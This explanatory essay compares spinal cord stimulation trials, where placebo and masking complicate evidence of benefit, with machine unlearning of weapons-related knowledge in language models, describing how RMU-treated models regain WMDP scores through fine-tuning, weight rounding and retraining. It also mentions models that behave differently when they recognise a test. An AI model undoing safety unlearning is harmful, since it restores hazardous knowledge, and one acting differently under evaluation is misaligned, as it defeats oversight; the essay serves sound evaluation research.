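The main outcome was the Oswestry Disability Index, a questionnaire about how much back pain limits ten everyday activities. Scores run from 0 to 100, and those above 40 count as severe disability. Patients' average score started at 44.7 and fell by 10.6 points with burst stimulation and by 9.3 points with placebo stimulation.

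| Outcome | Before | Burst | Placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Smallest change that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability (0–100) | 44.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 | −1.3 (−3.9 to 1.3) | 10 |
| Leg pain (0–10) | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.2) | 1 |
| Back pain (0–10) | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.1 | −0.4 (−0.8 to 0.04) | 1 |
| Quality of life (1 is perfect health) | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
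| Steps per day | 6,775 | 7,561 | 7,155 | 405 (−422 to 1,233) | – |

The difference of 1.3 points is an estimate, because another 50 patients would have given a slightly different figure. The confidence interval, which is the range of true average differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a benefit of 3.9 points to a harm of 1.3. Since that range includes zero, the trial did not show that burst stimulation reduces disability more than placebo does.

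Hara and colleagues took 10 points as the smallest change in disability that matters to a patient, and planned the trial to detect a difference of that size. Even the favourable end of the interval is less than 5 points, whereas a trial that was too small would have an interval wide enough to include a large benefit. The trial therefore gives fairly strong evidence against a worthwhile average benefit from this form of stimulation over three months. The same holds for leg pain and back pain, but not for quality of life, where the interval includes differences large enough to matter.

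But an average can hide variation between patients. If the pulses improved 13% of patients by 10 points and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would also be 1.3. The design could in principle identify such patients, because most patients had each setting twice and a real responder should do better with the pulses both times. The paper's chart of individual results averages each patient's two periods, so it doesn't show whether anyone did better both times.

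### Improvement without the pulses

Patients improved nearly as much with the stimulator off as with it on. Hara and colleagues attribute this to a powerful placebo effect, and an expensive operation, attentive staff and the lack of other options may all strengthen it. But the trial had no group without a stimulator, so some of the 9.3-point improvement with the stimulator off may have other causes. People tend to volunteer for an operation when their pain is bad, and some would have scored better a few months later anyway. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not separate any effect of the surgery itself.

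None of these explanations involves electrical pulses reaching the spinal cord. A patient can improve because of an intervention even if its supposed mechanism did nothing. Researchers therefore have to establish that the stimulation itself relieved the pain before asking whether it masked the pain or removed its cause.

Studies without a placebo can't establish whether stimulation itself relieves pain. *Effectiveness of Spinal Cord Stimulation in the Treatment of Lumbar Spine Pain* reports significant short-term improvement in 41 patients after burst stimulation, based on their scores before and after. The same comparison would have shown significant improvement in the Norwegian patients during their placebo periods. Adding a comparison group helps only partly if its members know they have no device. In *Treatment of Refractory Low Back Pain Using Passive Recharge Burst*, a randomised trial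 of a different version of burst stimulation, 72.6% of the patients assigned to stimulation had at least half their pain relieved at six months, compared with 7.1% of those assigned to ordinary medical care. These patients had not had back surgery, so the trial can't be compared directly with the Norwegian one, but expectation could account for a good part of the gap.

Likewise, if an AI model answers fewer dangerous questions after an unlearning procedure, the extra training may have disrupted it generally without acting on the intended knowledge. A copy of the original model given the same amount of training on unrelated material would be a rough counterpart to placebo stimulation. Concealing the test matters too, since some models behave differently when they recognise one.

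### Settings, patients and carry-over

Specialists in SCS immediately criticized the Norwegian result, mostly over the trial's stimulation settings. In *Spinal Cord Burst Stimulation vs Placebo Stimulation for Patients*, a letter to the journal that published the trial, Hunter, Rosenow and Russo (2023) argued that the trial had tested a fixed, previously unpublished strength of stimulation, not a validated treatment. Durbhakula and colleagues called it effectively a trial of placebo against placebo and added that clinics don't use this waveform on its own.

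Hara and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that secrecy prevented them from fine-tuning the pulses by discussing them openly with patients. However, they had followed the manufacturer's recommendations, and before each new period the nurse checked the system and measured again how strong a pulse had to be for the patient to feel it. Pulses at the strength they used may also have an effect, as the computer model of weak stimulation described earlier suggests, although that model used a different pattern of pulses.

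The objection does limit what the trial can show. The trial tested one programme, whereas clinics can try several, and it did not test conventional stimulation because patients can feel it. But if the critics are right that the setting was inert, disability improved by about 10 points with each of two inert treatments. That would make it harder to trust studies without a placebo, including those the critics cite in favour of SCS.

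They also object to the choice of patients. The test period used tingling stimulation, and someone who responds to that may not respond to bursts, which seems a fair criticism. They add that a 2-point fall in leg pain is too low a threshold, since a placebo alone could produce it. Requiring the usual 50% relief might have selected better candidates, but the British trial of test periods gives little reason to think so.

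Durbhakula and colleagues also object that the trial randomised patients only after the test period, which makes it unclear how many dropped out between the 65 who tried stimulation and the 42 who completed all four periods. This matters for estimating how many people the treatment would help overall, but less for comparing results with the stimulator on and off. Excluding people who got little relief in the test should, if anything, make stimulation look better.

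The trial's main outcome was disability, although it was testing a pain treatment. This choice seems not to have affected the conclusion, since the difference in leg pain was 0.2 points out of 10. Step counts, which don't depend on patients' own reports, also showed no clear difference.

Carry-over is a more serious problem. If relief from a burst period lasted into the placebo period after it, the placebo would look better than it should. Hara and colleagues answer that the periods were long and that they collected scores only at the end of each, when any earlier effect should have worn off. Relief would have had to last about three months without stimulation to distort the comparison much. They could have checked this by comparing the 24 patients who started with bursts to the 26 who started with placebo, using only the first period, but they did not analyse the effects of period or order.

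A crossover trial relies on the assumption that the treatment masks the pain without removing its cause. If stimulation had removed the cause, patients who started with bursts would have stayed better during their placebo periods, and the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the design is poorly suited to detecting it.

### The Cochrane reviews and their critics

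Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, has assessed SCS twice in recent years. Its 2021 review covered chronic pain in general. According to Hara and colleagues, it included 15 randomised trials with 908 patients and found only low-certainty evidence of benefit.

Cochrane's *Spinal cord stimulation for low back pain*, published in 2023, covered 13 trials with 699 patients. Ten trials compared stimulation with placebo, but most of the 13 measured results less than a month after treatment, and none had placebo results at a year or more. Ten of the 13 had financial ties to manufacturers. The only six-month results came from the Norwegian trial, whose patients spent up to six months on each setting, in three-month periods. The reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that stimulation probably does not improve pain, function or quality of life compared with placebo,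 and that the data do not support using it for low back pain outside clinical trials.

In the three trials that added SCS to ordinary medical care without a placebo, patients with stimulators scored 16.2 points better on a 100-point scale of function. In the Norwegian trial, the difference was 1.3 points. This gap shows how much the estimated benefit can depend on the comparison, but it doesn't measure the placebo response, because the patients and devices also differed and the three trials' results varied a good deal.

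Durbhakula and colleagues asked Cochrane to retract or correct the review. They object that the reviewers searched for trials up to June 2022, then added the Norwegian trial, published that October, without repeating the search. That complaint is reasonable, but the critics don't name a comparable placebo trial that a new search would have found. They also object that the reviewers dropped one trial from a secondary analysis of the studies without a placebo. Patients with stimulators were 7.4 times as likely to have half their pain relieved when that trial was included, and 4.2 times as likely when it was not. Because these studies had no placebo, neither figure separates the effect of the pulses from the effect of expectation.

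They also argue that the review should have counted large trials comparing one form of SCS with another. Whether such trials help depends on whether patients can tell the treatments apart. *A Care-Level-Stratified Algorithm for Neuromodulation in Persistent Spinal Pain Syndrome Type 2*, a review from September 2026, discusses one such trial, in which burst stimulation did better than conventional stimulation. Because burst stimulation later did no better than placebo in Norway, this review suggests that patients may have expected more from it.

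The same review describes better evidence for the critics' case. In a double-blind trial called Evoke, one group had stimulators that adjust each pulse to the spinal cord's response, and the other had stimulators that do not. After three years, 77.6% of the first group counted as responders, compared with 49.3% of the second. If patients couldn't tell the two apart, expectation doesn't explain that difference, so the pulses must have had some effect. The manufacturer sponsored the trial, and without a placebo group it can't show how much of the total relief came from the pulses.

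Durbhakula and colleagues would accept "inconclusive" as a verdict on whether SCS works better than placebo. Cochrane's "probably" seems justified for the burst setting tested in Norway. But one trial with 50 patients, all selected for leg pain, is limited evidence for extending it to every kind of SCS for low back pain. Traeger, Gilbert and colleagues, who wrote the review, replied to the criticism in the same journal in *Response to Durbhakula and colleagues* (2023).

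### Placebo trials since 2023

According to the September 2026 review, the Norwegian trial is still the only rigorously blinded, placebo-controlled trial in the field. A British team planned to test stimulation at 10,000 pulses a second against a sham treatment in people with low back pain who had never had back surgery. The registry entry, *Sham controlled RCT on 10kHz high frequency spinal cord stimulation*, lists the trial as terminated, with 41 patients enrolled.

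A new trial addresses several objections to the Norwegian one. Sahlgrenska University Hospital's *Placebo Effect In Spinal Cord Electrical Stimulation for Pain* describes a plan to give 50 patients in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands three months of stimulation too weak to feel and three months without stimulation. The researchers will optimise the settings, admit only patients who had at least 50% relief during a two-week test, and use leg pain as the main outcome. They were still recruiting in December 2025.

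### Australia's regulator and its health department

The Australian government has carried out two reviews of SCS, and neither banned it. In 2022 the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, began reviewing every stimulator on its register after a growing number of reports about safety and performance. It required companies to submit their clinical data, complaints and incident records.

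The TGA cancelled 12 register entries as a result, eight for the Nalu system on 19 June 2024 and four for Medtronic products on 12 July 2024. An entry can cover a single component, and the Nalu entries include leads, a programmer and an anchor that holds a lead in place. In all 12 cases, the TGA's reason was that the company had provided too little information to show that the product met basic safety and performance requirements. The cancellations were not findings that the products were harmful or worked no better than placebo.

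Many other entries ended at the companies' request. The TGA's *FOI 26-2354* (2025), a document released under freedom of information law, lists entries held by Medtronic and Abbott that ended from 2012 onwards. The TGA cancelled only four of these on its own decision, all held by Medtronic. The companies requested the other cancellations and did not have to give reasons. On 7 June 2024 Medtronic gave up entries for its Intellis and Vanta generators, and five weeks later the TGA cancelled other entries for the same two models. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show why Medtronic acted. The document doesn't cover Nalu because the freedom of information request didn't include its supplier.

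For stimulators that stayed on the register, the TGA imposed conditions such as further clinical studies or a narrower description of which patients should receive them. It did not recall the cancelled products, and it advised that patients who already had one did not need it removed.

When stimulators were added to the list that sets what Australian private insurers pay for implants, they did not go through the assessment that the health department's expert committees now carry out. The Australian Department of Health's *Spinal cord stimulator post-listing review* (draft, February 2026) states that the effectiveness of SCS compared with standard care "remains uncertain". The department still proposes to keep stimulators on the list, but to lower what insurers pay for them, because insurers were paying more for them than for similar implants, such as deep brain stimulators, without a clear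 justification. The payment for a non-rechargeable generator would fall from A$21,660 to A$13,592, and for a rechargeable one from A$23,465 to A$17,283. The department asked for comments on the draft before making a final decision.

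## Measuring the cause apart from the pain: heart disease and nerve damage

To find out what a treatment has done to the cause of pain, doctors need to measure the cause separately from the pain, and they have no good way to do this for most chronic back pain. Heart disease and diabetic nerve damage are easier to study. Whatever the patient feels, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a scan can show that heart muscle is short of blood, and a laboratory can count the nerve fibres in a skin sample.

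### Angina and the hidden heart attack

Angina is chest pain caused by ischaemia, which occurs when the heart muscle needs more oxygen than its blood supply delivers, usually because the coronary arteries have narrowed. Some patients have severe angina despite drugs, stents and bypass surgery, and a few of them receive SCS. *Device-Based Therapies for Refractory Angina* describes a typical regime of three one-hour sessions a day, with extra stimulation during attacks.

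The pain is also a warning. It makes people stop and rest, and it can be the first sign of a heart attack. Doctors feared that a stimulator would hide the warning without reducing the danger.

In 1994, Andersen and colleagues studied whether SCS hides the pain of infarction in 50 patients who had stimulators for angina. Ten had a probable infarction, and nine of them still felt the pain. SCS therefore doesn't hide every infarction, but ten cases are too few to estimate precisely how many go unfelt. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from less than 1% to 45%. Huh's *Spinal Cord Stimulation for Managing Angina from Coronary Artery Disease* describes another series of 23 patients in which two had infarctions, both with typical pain. Adding those two cases only lowers the upper limit to 38%.

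Some people without stimulators also have painless infarctions, so the one unfelt case may have been unrelated to the treatment. However, if doctors looked for infarctions mainly when patients complained of pain, they would have missed some of the painless ones.

Death rates are only indirect evidence. The largest randomised trial, ESBY, assigned 53 patients to SCS and 51 to bypass surgery. Within six months, one patient in the SCS group and seven in the surgery group had died. This is reassuring about the overall safety of SCS, but because bypass surgery has serious risks, the comparison is weak evidence of whether patients with stimulators miss warnings.

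### Making the heart work harder

Clas Mannheimer's group tested more directly whether pain and ischaemia still occurred together during stimulation. They sped up patients' hearts with pacing, in which electrical signals set the heart rate, until angina began. Meanwhile, they measured ischaemia by the lactate that heart muscle produces when it is short of oxygen, and by the drop in a part of the ECG trace called the ST segment.

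Huh reports that at a heart rate that had previously caused angina, the heart produced less lactate during stimulation and the ST segment dropped less. Patients could also tolerate a faster rate. When the researchers raised the rate further, the pain came back, and by then lactate production and the drop in the ST segment had reached the same levels as during pacing without stimulation.

With SCS, the pain returned at about the usual level of ischaemia. If SCS had only blocked the pain, ischaemia at a given heart rate would have stayed the same, and patients would have felt no pain, or felt it only once the ischaemia was worse than before. In these patients, SCS seems to have reduced the shortage of oxygen and left pain working as a warning.

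A separate study of 14 patients, also described by Huh, supports the same conclusion. During exercise, at 90% of the highest heart rate patients had reached before treatment, the total drop in the ST segment was 2.6 mm with SCS, compared with 3.5 mm before. During pacing, angina began at 150 beats a minute, up from 143. These are modest changes in a small group, but a patient's hopes are less likely to affect an ECG than a pain score.

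Mannheimer's group also found that the heart used less oxygen during stimulation and that less blood flowed through it. SCS therefore seems to have reduced the heart's demand for oxygen without increasing the supply. One theory is that it calms the sympathetic nerves, which make the heart work harder, but Huh finds the evidence for this weak. These studies give no evidence that the narrowed arteries widened. SCS therefore partly corrected the cause of angina if we count ischaemia as the cause, but not if we count the narrowed arteries.

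Bypass surgery does increase the heart's blood supply by giving blood a route around the narrowing. In ESBY, the two groups reported similar relief at six months, but the surgery group had less ST depression at comparable workloads (p = 0.0009) and a greater gain in exercise capacity (p = 0.02). A doctor judging by symptoms alone would have thought the two treatments worked equally well on the heart.

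Researchers still dispute whether SCS reduces ischaemia. *Son of a Lesser God*, a review of treatments for this kind of angina, calls that effect "more debated" than the pain relief. Taylor, De Vries and colleagues (2009), in *Spinal cord stimulation in the treatment of refractory angina*, found seven randomised trials, with only 270 patients in total. Vervaat, van der Gaag and colleagues (2020), in *Improvement in quality of life and angina pectoris*, followed 87 patients for a year, but their study can't show whether SCS reduces ischaemia because it used questionnaires and had no comparison group.

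### Relief first, blood flow later

Scans of blood flow in the heart have given mixed results. Huh cites one study that found no significant change during exercise. Another scanned 15 patients with the stimulator off and then on, and flow increased in 47 of 75 regions of heart muscle, but about half the regions would show some increase by chance. *Effects of spinal cord stimulation on myocardial blood flow* (1996) reports that blood was spread more evenly through the muscle after treatment. However, flow reserve, the amount by which flow can rise above its resting level, fell even though the patients felt better.

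Diedrichs, Zobel and colleagues followed 31 patients in Cologne for longer (*Symptomatic relief precedes improvement of myocardial blood flow*, 2005). They scanned each patient's heart at rest and under stress, using a radioactive tracer that shows where blood reaches the muscle.

| Measure | Before SCS | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of fast-acting nitrate per week | 12.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
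| Distance walked in six minutes (metres) | 143 | 225 | 251 |
| Quality of life (0–100, higher is better) | 39 | 73 | 75 |
| Patients with better blood flow than before | – | 6 of 29 | 16 of 27 |
| Patients with worse blood flow than before | – | 7 of 29 | 1 of 27 |

By three months the patients were taking far less medicine for attacks and walking much further, but their blood flow was no better overall. It improved only later, after the symptoms had levelled off, so the early relief can't have come from better blood flow. Diedrichs and colleagues suggest that the relief allowed patients to be more active, and that the activity helped new small vessels grow around the narrowed arteries. If so, SCS first masked the pain, and the masking then led to a partial repair.

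The study had no control group, so it can't show that blood flow would have stayed the same without a stimulator. Patients had to have ischaemia on a scan to enter, and people chosen for a bad result tend to do better on the next test by chance. But that improvement should have shown up at three months as well, and it didn't. Three patients whose pain did not improve dropped out and had no further scans, and another patient died of cancer. Even if blood flow had worsened in all four, 16 of the 31 would still have improved.

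Mannheimer's group saw less ischaemia during pacing while the stimulator was running, but Diedrichs and colleagues saw no overall change in their scans after three months. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two methods measure different things. The scans show where blood goes, and they were compared at a similar strain on the heart, so they could have missed a fall in the heart's demand for oxygen.

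### Unchanged sensation in complex regional pain syndrome

The Maastricht researchers, whose patients with CRPS had less pain for about two years, also tested what those patients could feel. They pressed nylon filaments of increasing stiffness against nine points on the hand or foot, and warmed or cooled the skin with a plate. They recorded the lightest pressure and smallest temperature change each patient noticed, called the detection threshold, and when each stimulus began to hurt. They compared 24 patients who had stimulators with 29 who did not.

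Stimulation had no lasting effect on detection thresholds, although patients with stimulators were slightly less sensitive to pressure at one and three months. SCS therefore relieved pain without making the limb numb. It also had no significant effect on the point at which pressure, heat or cold became painful.

In a simpler test, which may be the most informative one for masking, the researchers stroked the skin with a soft brush and asked how much it hurt. Pain from a light touch is a typical sign of central sensitisation, the overreaction of pain-signalling neurons described earlier. If SCS had calmed those neurons, the brush should have hurt much less. The typical score fell by only 0.4 points out of 10, which was not significantly different from the change in patients without stimulators.

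These results fit masking better than repair, but they don't prove masking. In type 1 CRPS, doctors find no damaged nerve, so nobody knows whether a detection threshold measures the cause of the pain or something that accompanies it. The main comparison also had the selection problem described earlier, because the group without stimulators included patients who had failed the test period.

Pain thresholds rose over the year in the patients as a whole, with or without a stimulator. The researchers suspected that the patients had got used to the tests.

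### Better sensation in diabetic neuropathy

In diabetic neuropathy, high blood sugar and other effects of diabetes damage the nerves, usually starting in the feet. Many patients have both pain and numbness, and the numbness is dangerous because they may not notice a wound. *Structural and Functional Impact of Spinal Cord Stimulation in Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* describes the loss of fine nerve endings in the skin as a hallmark of damage to small nerve fibres. People who have had diabetes longer tend to have lost more of these endings.

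An earlier trial, SENZA-PDN, had suggested that stimulation at 10,000 pulses a second might improve sensation as well as pain. After two years, 65.7% of the patients with stimulators had better results on neurological examination. But the examiners knew who had a stimulator. Patients in the comparison group could also switch to SCS after six months, as He and colleagues point out, so the later results are not a randomised comparison.

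In a new trial, PDN-Sensory, examiners did not know which treatment patients had received. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Spinal cord stimulation eases pain and improves sensation* (2026) announced the results in September, the day *Diabetes Care* published them. The trial randomly assigned 91 people at 13 American centres to ordinary medical care with or without SCS. At six months, pain had fallen by at least half in 79.4% of those who had test stimulation, compared with 4% of those on ordinary care alone. Among patients with a permanent device who completed six months, 55.2% had a meaningful improvement in sensation, compared with 25% of those on ordinary care alone.

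The announcement describes this improvement as a better ability to detect touch, temperature, vibration and body position, but the score behind it also includes symptoms that patients report, such as numbness, tingling and unsteadiness. *Evaluating pain and neurological function* (Pop-Busui, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), the published plan for the trial, lists five such symptoms and five tests of sensation in the legs and feet, each worth up to 3 points. A fall of 3 points out of 30 counted as an improvement.

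The examiners didn't know which treatment each patient had received, but the patients did, and half the points depend on what patients say about their symptoms. These scores also depend on how much each symptom interferes with life. Numbness scores 3 if it spoils a patient's wellbeing and daily activities, and 1 if it affects neither. A patient who sleeps and walks better because the pain has eased might mind the numbness less, so that score could fall from 3 to 1, and the tingling score could fall by another point, even if the patient is no better at feeling a pinprick. Separate results for the five sensory tests would be more convincing than the total.

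The sensory comparison also excluded patients who never received a permanent device, usually because test stimulation had not halved their pain. As in the Maastricht trial, this exclusion may favour SCS.

### Nerve fibres in the skin

Skin biopsies don't rely on self-report. The researchers took small samples from the calf and thigh and sent them to a central laboratory. In the SCS group, the density of fine nerve fibres in the lower calf rose by an average of 56%, which expectation can't easily explain. The group on ordinary care had no significant change.

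But a large percentage change can be a small absolute one when few fibres are left. The trial also stopped early because the results were already good enough, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Nevro, which makes the stimulator, paid for the trial. The school says the trial was not designed to show whether nerves regrew or whether SCS slows the disease. The researchers plan to follow patients for a year to see whether the changes last.

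The foot doctor David Armstrong, who helped plan the trial, used to compare this kind of stimulation to noise-cancelling headphones. The device might filter out the pain and let ordinary touch through without changing the damaged nerves. Pop-Busui and colleagues cite experiments that fit this idea, in which stimulation strengthened weak vibration and warmth signals in the spinal cords of diabetic rodents. After the new results, Armstrong suggested in *Noise-Cancelling Headphones—or Something More?* (2026) that the treatment may also be changing the underlying "wiring".

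Even if the nerve fibres did grow back, the pulses may not have acted on them directly. In the earlier trial, some patients with type 2 diabetes lost weight and had lower blood sugar after two years with a stimulator. Pain relief may have helped them be more active, much as Diedrichs and colleagues propose for angina, and better control of the diabetes could help the nerves.

The contrast with CRPS doesn't show that SCS repairs one disease and only masks the other, because the Maastricht patients had conventional stimulation, the diabetic patients had 10,000 pulses a second, and researchers measured sensation differently in the two groups. Switching the stimulator off and repeating the sensory tests would help distinguish repair from masking in diabetic neuropathy. A gain in sensation that came only from filtering out pain should disappear, whereas regrown nerve fibres should go on carrying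 signals. Both effects could also occur in the same patient, and then only part of the gain would remain. A pain score taken while the stimulator was running could be the same in all three cases.

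## Hazardous knowledge unlearned and then recovered

Like a pain score taken with the stimulator running, a test score taken straight after unlearning doesn't distinguish suppression from removal. But researchers can make exact copies of a model, as no doctor can with a patient, then train each copy on something different and see what knowledge returns.

Researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge from models unlearned with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from March 2024. Its inventors reported that it cut three models' scores on questions related to biological weapons and hacking almost to the level of guessing. By the end of 2024, several other groups had recovered most of the lost points. RMU is now old, but researchers still use it for comparison, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

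### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Specialists wrote the test's 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right.

Because publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the dropped biology questions private and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B, a small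 open-weight model, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The argument about low scores is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but much weaker for one that was trained to unlearn it.

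### What RMU does inside the model

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use. RMU trains the model to garble its activations when it processes dangerous text and to keep them unchanged when it processes ordinary text. The dangerous text, called the forget set, consists of biology papers and hacking material related to the WMDP questions. The ordinary text, called the retain set, consists of Wikipedia articles.

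Write h(t) for the activations of token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(t) for the activations of the same token in a frozen copy of the original. RMU picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. A number c sets how far to push. The forget loss is

L(forget) = average over tokens in the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Training lowers this loss by pushing the activations of every dangerous token towards the same large and meaningless vector, c·u. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the size of the vector matters more than its direction, because later layers have trouble processing such large activations. The retain loss is

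L(retain) = average over tokens in the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

This penalises any change in how the model represents ordinary text. The full loss is L(forget) + α·L(retain), where α sets the weight on preserving the model's other abilities.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, a token's activations started at (1, 2), and c·u was (6, 8). If the token came from the forget set, its loss would start at 5² + 6² = 61 and fall to zero as the activations moved to (6, 8). If it came from the retain set, its loss would start at zero, and the same move would add 61α.

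Neither loss measures whether the model still stores a fact. RMU also changes parameters in only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore hide knowledge more than unlearn it.

The scores nevertheless fell sharply. MMLU in the table is a general test with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
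| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but its scores fell more in subjects close to the unlearned material. Virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and computer security fell from 65% to 45%. Its score on the WMDP chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%, but the team had not tried to remove chemistry knowledge.

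Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the activations at each layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But RMU had deliberately scrambled the activations that the probes read, so the facts could still be stored in the parameters.

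In a further test, they fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their work, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can apply unlearning after all other training. That is a fair answer for such a company, but it doesn't help with open-weight models. The result is also weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the model may have learned it again from the forget set.

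### Ten documents about other biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used much less informative text. They fine-tuned the RMU team's published Zephyr model on ten examples from a collection meant to preserve general biology knowledge, which excludes the topics of the WMDP questions.

They did the same with two models they had treated themselves. On one they had used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes dangerous answers less likely. On the other they had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety fine-tuning, which here taught the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. The last column of the table shows the points each model regained divided by the points it had lost.

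| Treatment | Score after treatment (%) | Score after ten examples (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |

The retraining barely affected MMLU scores. With more examples from the same collection, all three models recovered fully. RMU, which was supposed to remove knowledge, was easier to reverse here than training that only taught the model to refuse. NPO was harder to reverse, but it had lowered the MMLU score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU.

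Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated to the questions, which is a little strong because both are about biology. But the treated model regained about 32 percentage points, or roughly 400 specialised questions, and ten texts on other topics could hardly contain that many answers. The researchers also raised the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing any of its parameters, so the answers must already have been in the model.

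Fine-tuning can recover unlearned biology knowledge even when the text is unrelated to biology. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned unlearned models on general web pages. Models treated with RMU or an older method, LLMU, then scored about as high on biology as the original model, and in some cases slightly higher. Doshi and Stickland suggest that both methods had taught the models to filter harmful questions without removing the underlying information.

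Che and colleagues compared a wider range of methods and, according to Łucki and colleagues, found eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, vulnerable to standard attacks to varying degrees. However, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), two ways of rewording or padding the question consistently failed to bring knowledge back. A tester who had tried only those might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

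Another recovery test uses no new text. It stores a model's parameters less precisely, as people often do to save memory, much as one might round 0.4137 to 0.41. Unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities tend to change each parameter only slightly. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.4137 to 0.4139, rounding turns both into 0.41, and the change disappears. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with such methods kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and that rounding raised this to 83%. Their main tests used news articles and books, not weapons knowledge. Rounding can't teach a model anything, so a higher score afterwards is good evidence that the knowledge was there before.

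### Loosely related text and a control that never knew

When recovery does involve training, the training text may contain clues to the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to rule this out. They gathered general background on the subjects of some WMDP questions and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, remove any passage that gave an answer. They then asked the retrained models to write out answers instead of choosing from options, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

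One model's average rating was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent. Retraining raised it to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. However, GPT-4 may have missed indirect clues, and Hu and colleagues had no comparable model that had never learned the WMDP material.

They did have such a control for another task, which used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. No ordinary model knows these authors, so the researchers first taught the facts to a small model and then used gradient ascent to unlearn them. Next they retrained it on questions about some of each author's books and asked about a book that the retraining text never mentioned. After light unlearning, the model named that book more than 70% of the time. A model that had never studied the authors never named it when given the same text, so the title didn't come from the text. Heavier unlearning made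 the titles harder to recover.

A simpler experiment helps explain how retraining on a text can bring back something the text doesn't contain. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side. They applied unlearning until the model no longer produced the pair, then retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the retrained model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test. With five appearances it did so in 97% of tests, with three in 23%, and with one in none. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the association between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

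### Facts that cannot give each other away

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test unlearning with facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They make a model unlearn all of these facts, retrain it on a random four-fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining text doesn't need to be filtered for clues, because learning the year of a treaty doesn't reveal the year of an earthquake. If the retrained model can date the earthquake, it must have kept that date through the unlearning.

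This works because unlearning often seems to teach a model a general habit of getting a certain kind of question wrong. Retraining it to answer some of those questions then breaks the habit for the rest. A tester can retrain the model a good deal without worrying about teaching it the test answers, which is harder when the training text and the test questions overlap.

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean for a fact to be gone. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Write Y for the answer, θ for the model's parameters and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

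I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The correct year is 1948. Had it been 1949, the original model would have learned 1949 instead, but after complete unlearning its parameters would look the same apart from chance differences in training. Someone who inspected them could do no better than toss a coin. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-back facts as a substitute. Their definition covers single facts, whereas matching a retrained model would also cover skills.

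They tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. One of the others combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on material the model should keep. The other trains the model on wrong answers. Besides the historical dates, the facts came from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The main results come from models whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%. The measure was

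recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both models get the same practice because familiarity with the question format can raise any model's score. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods.

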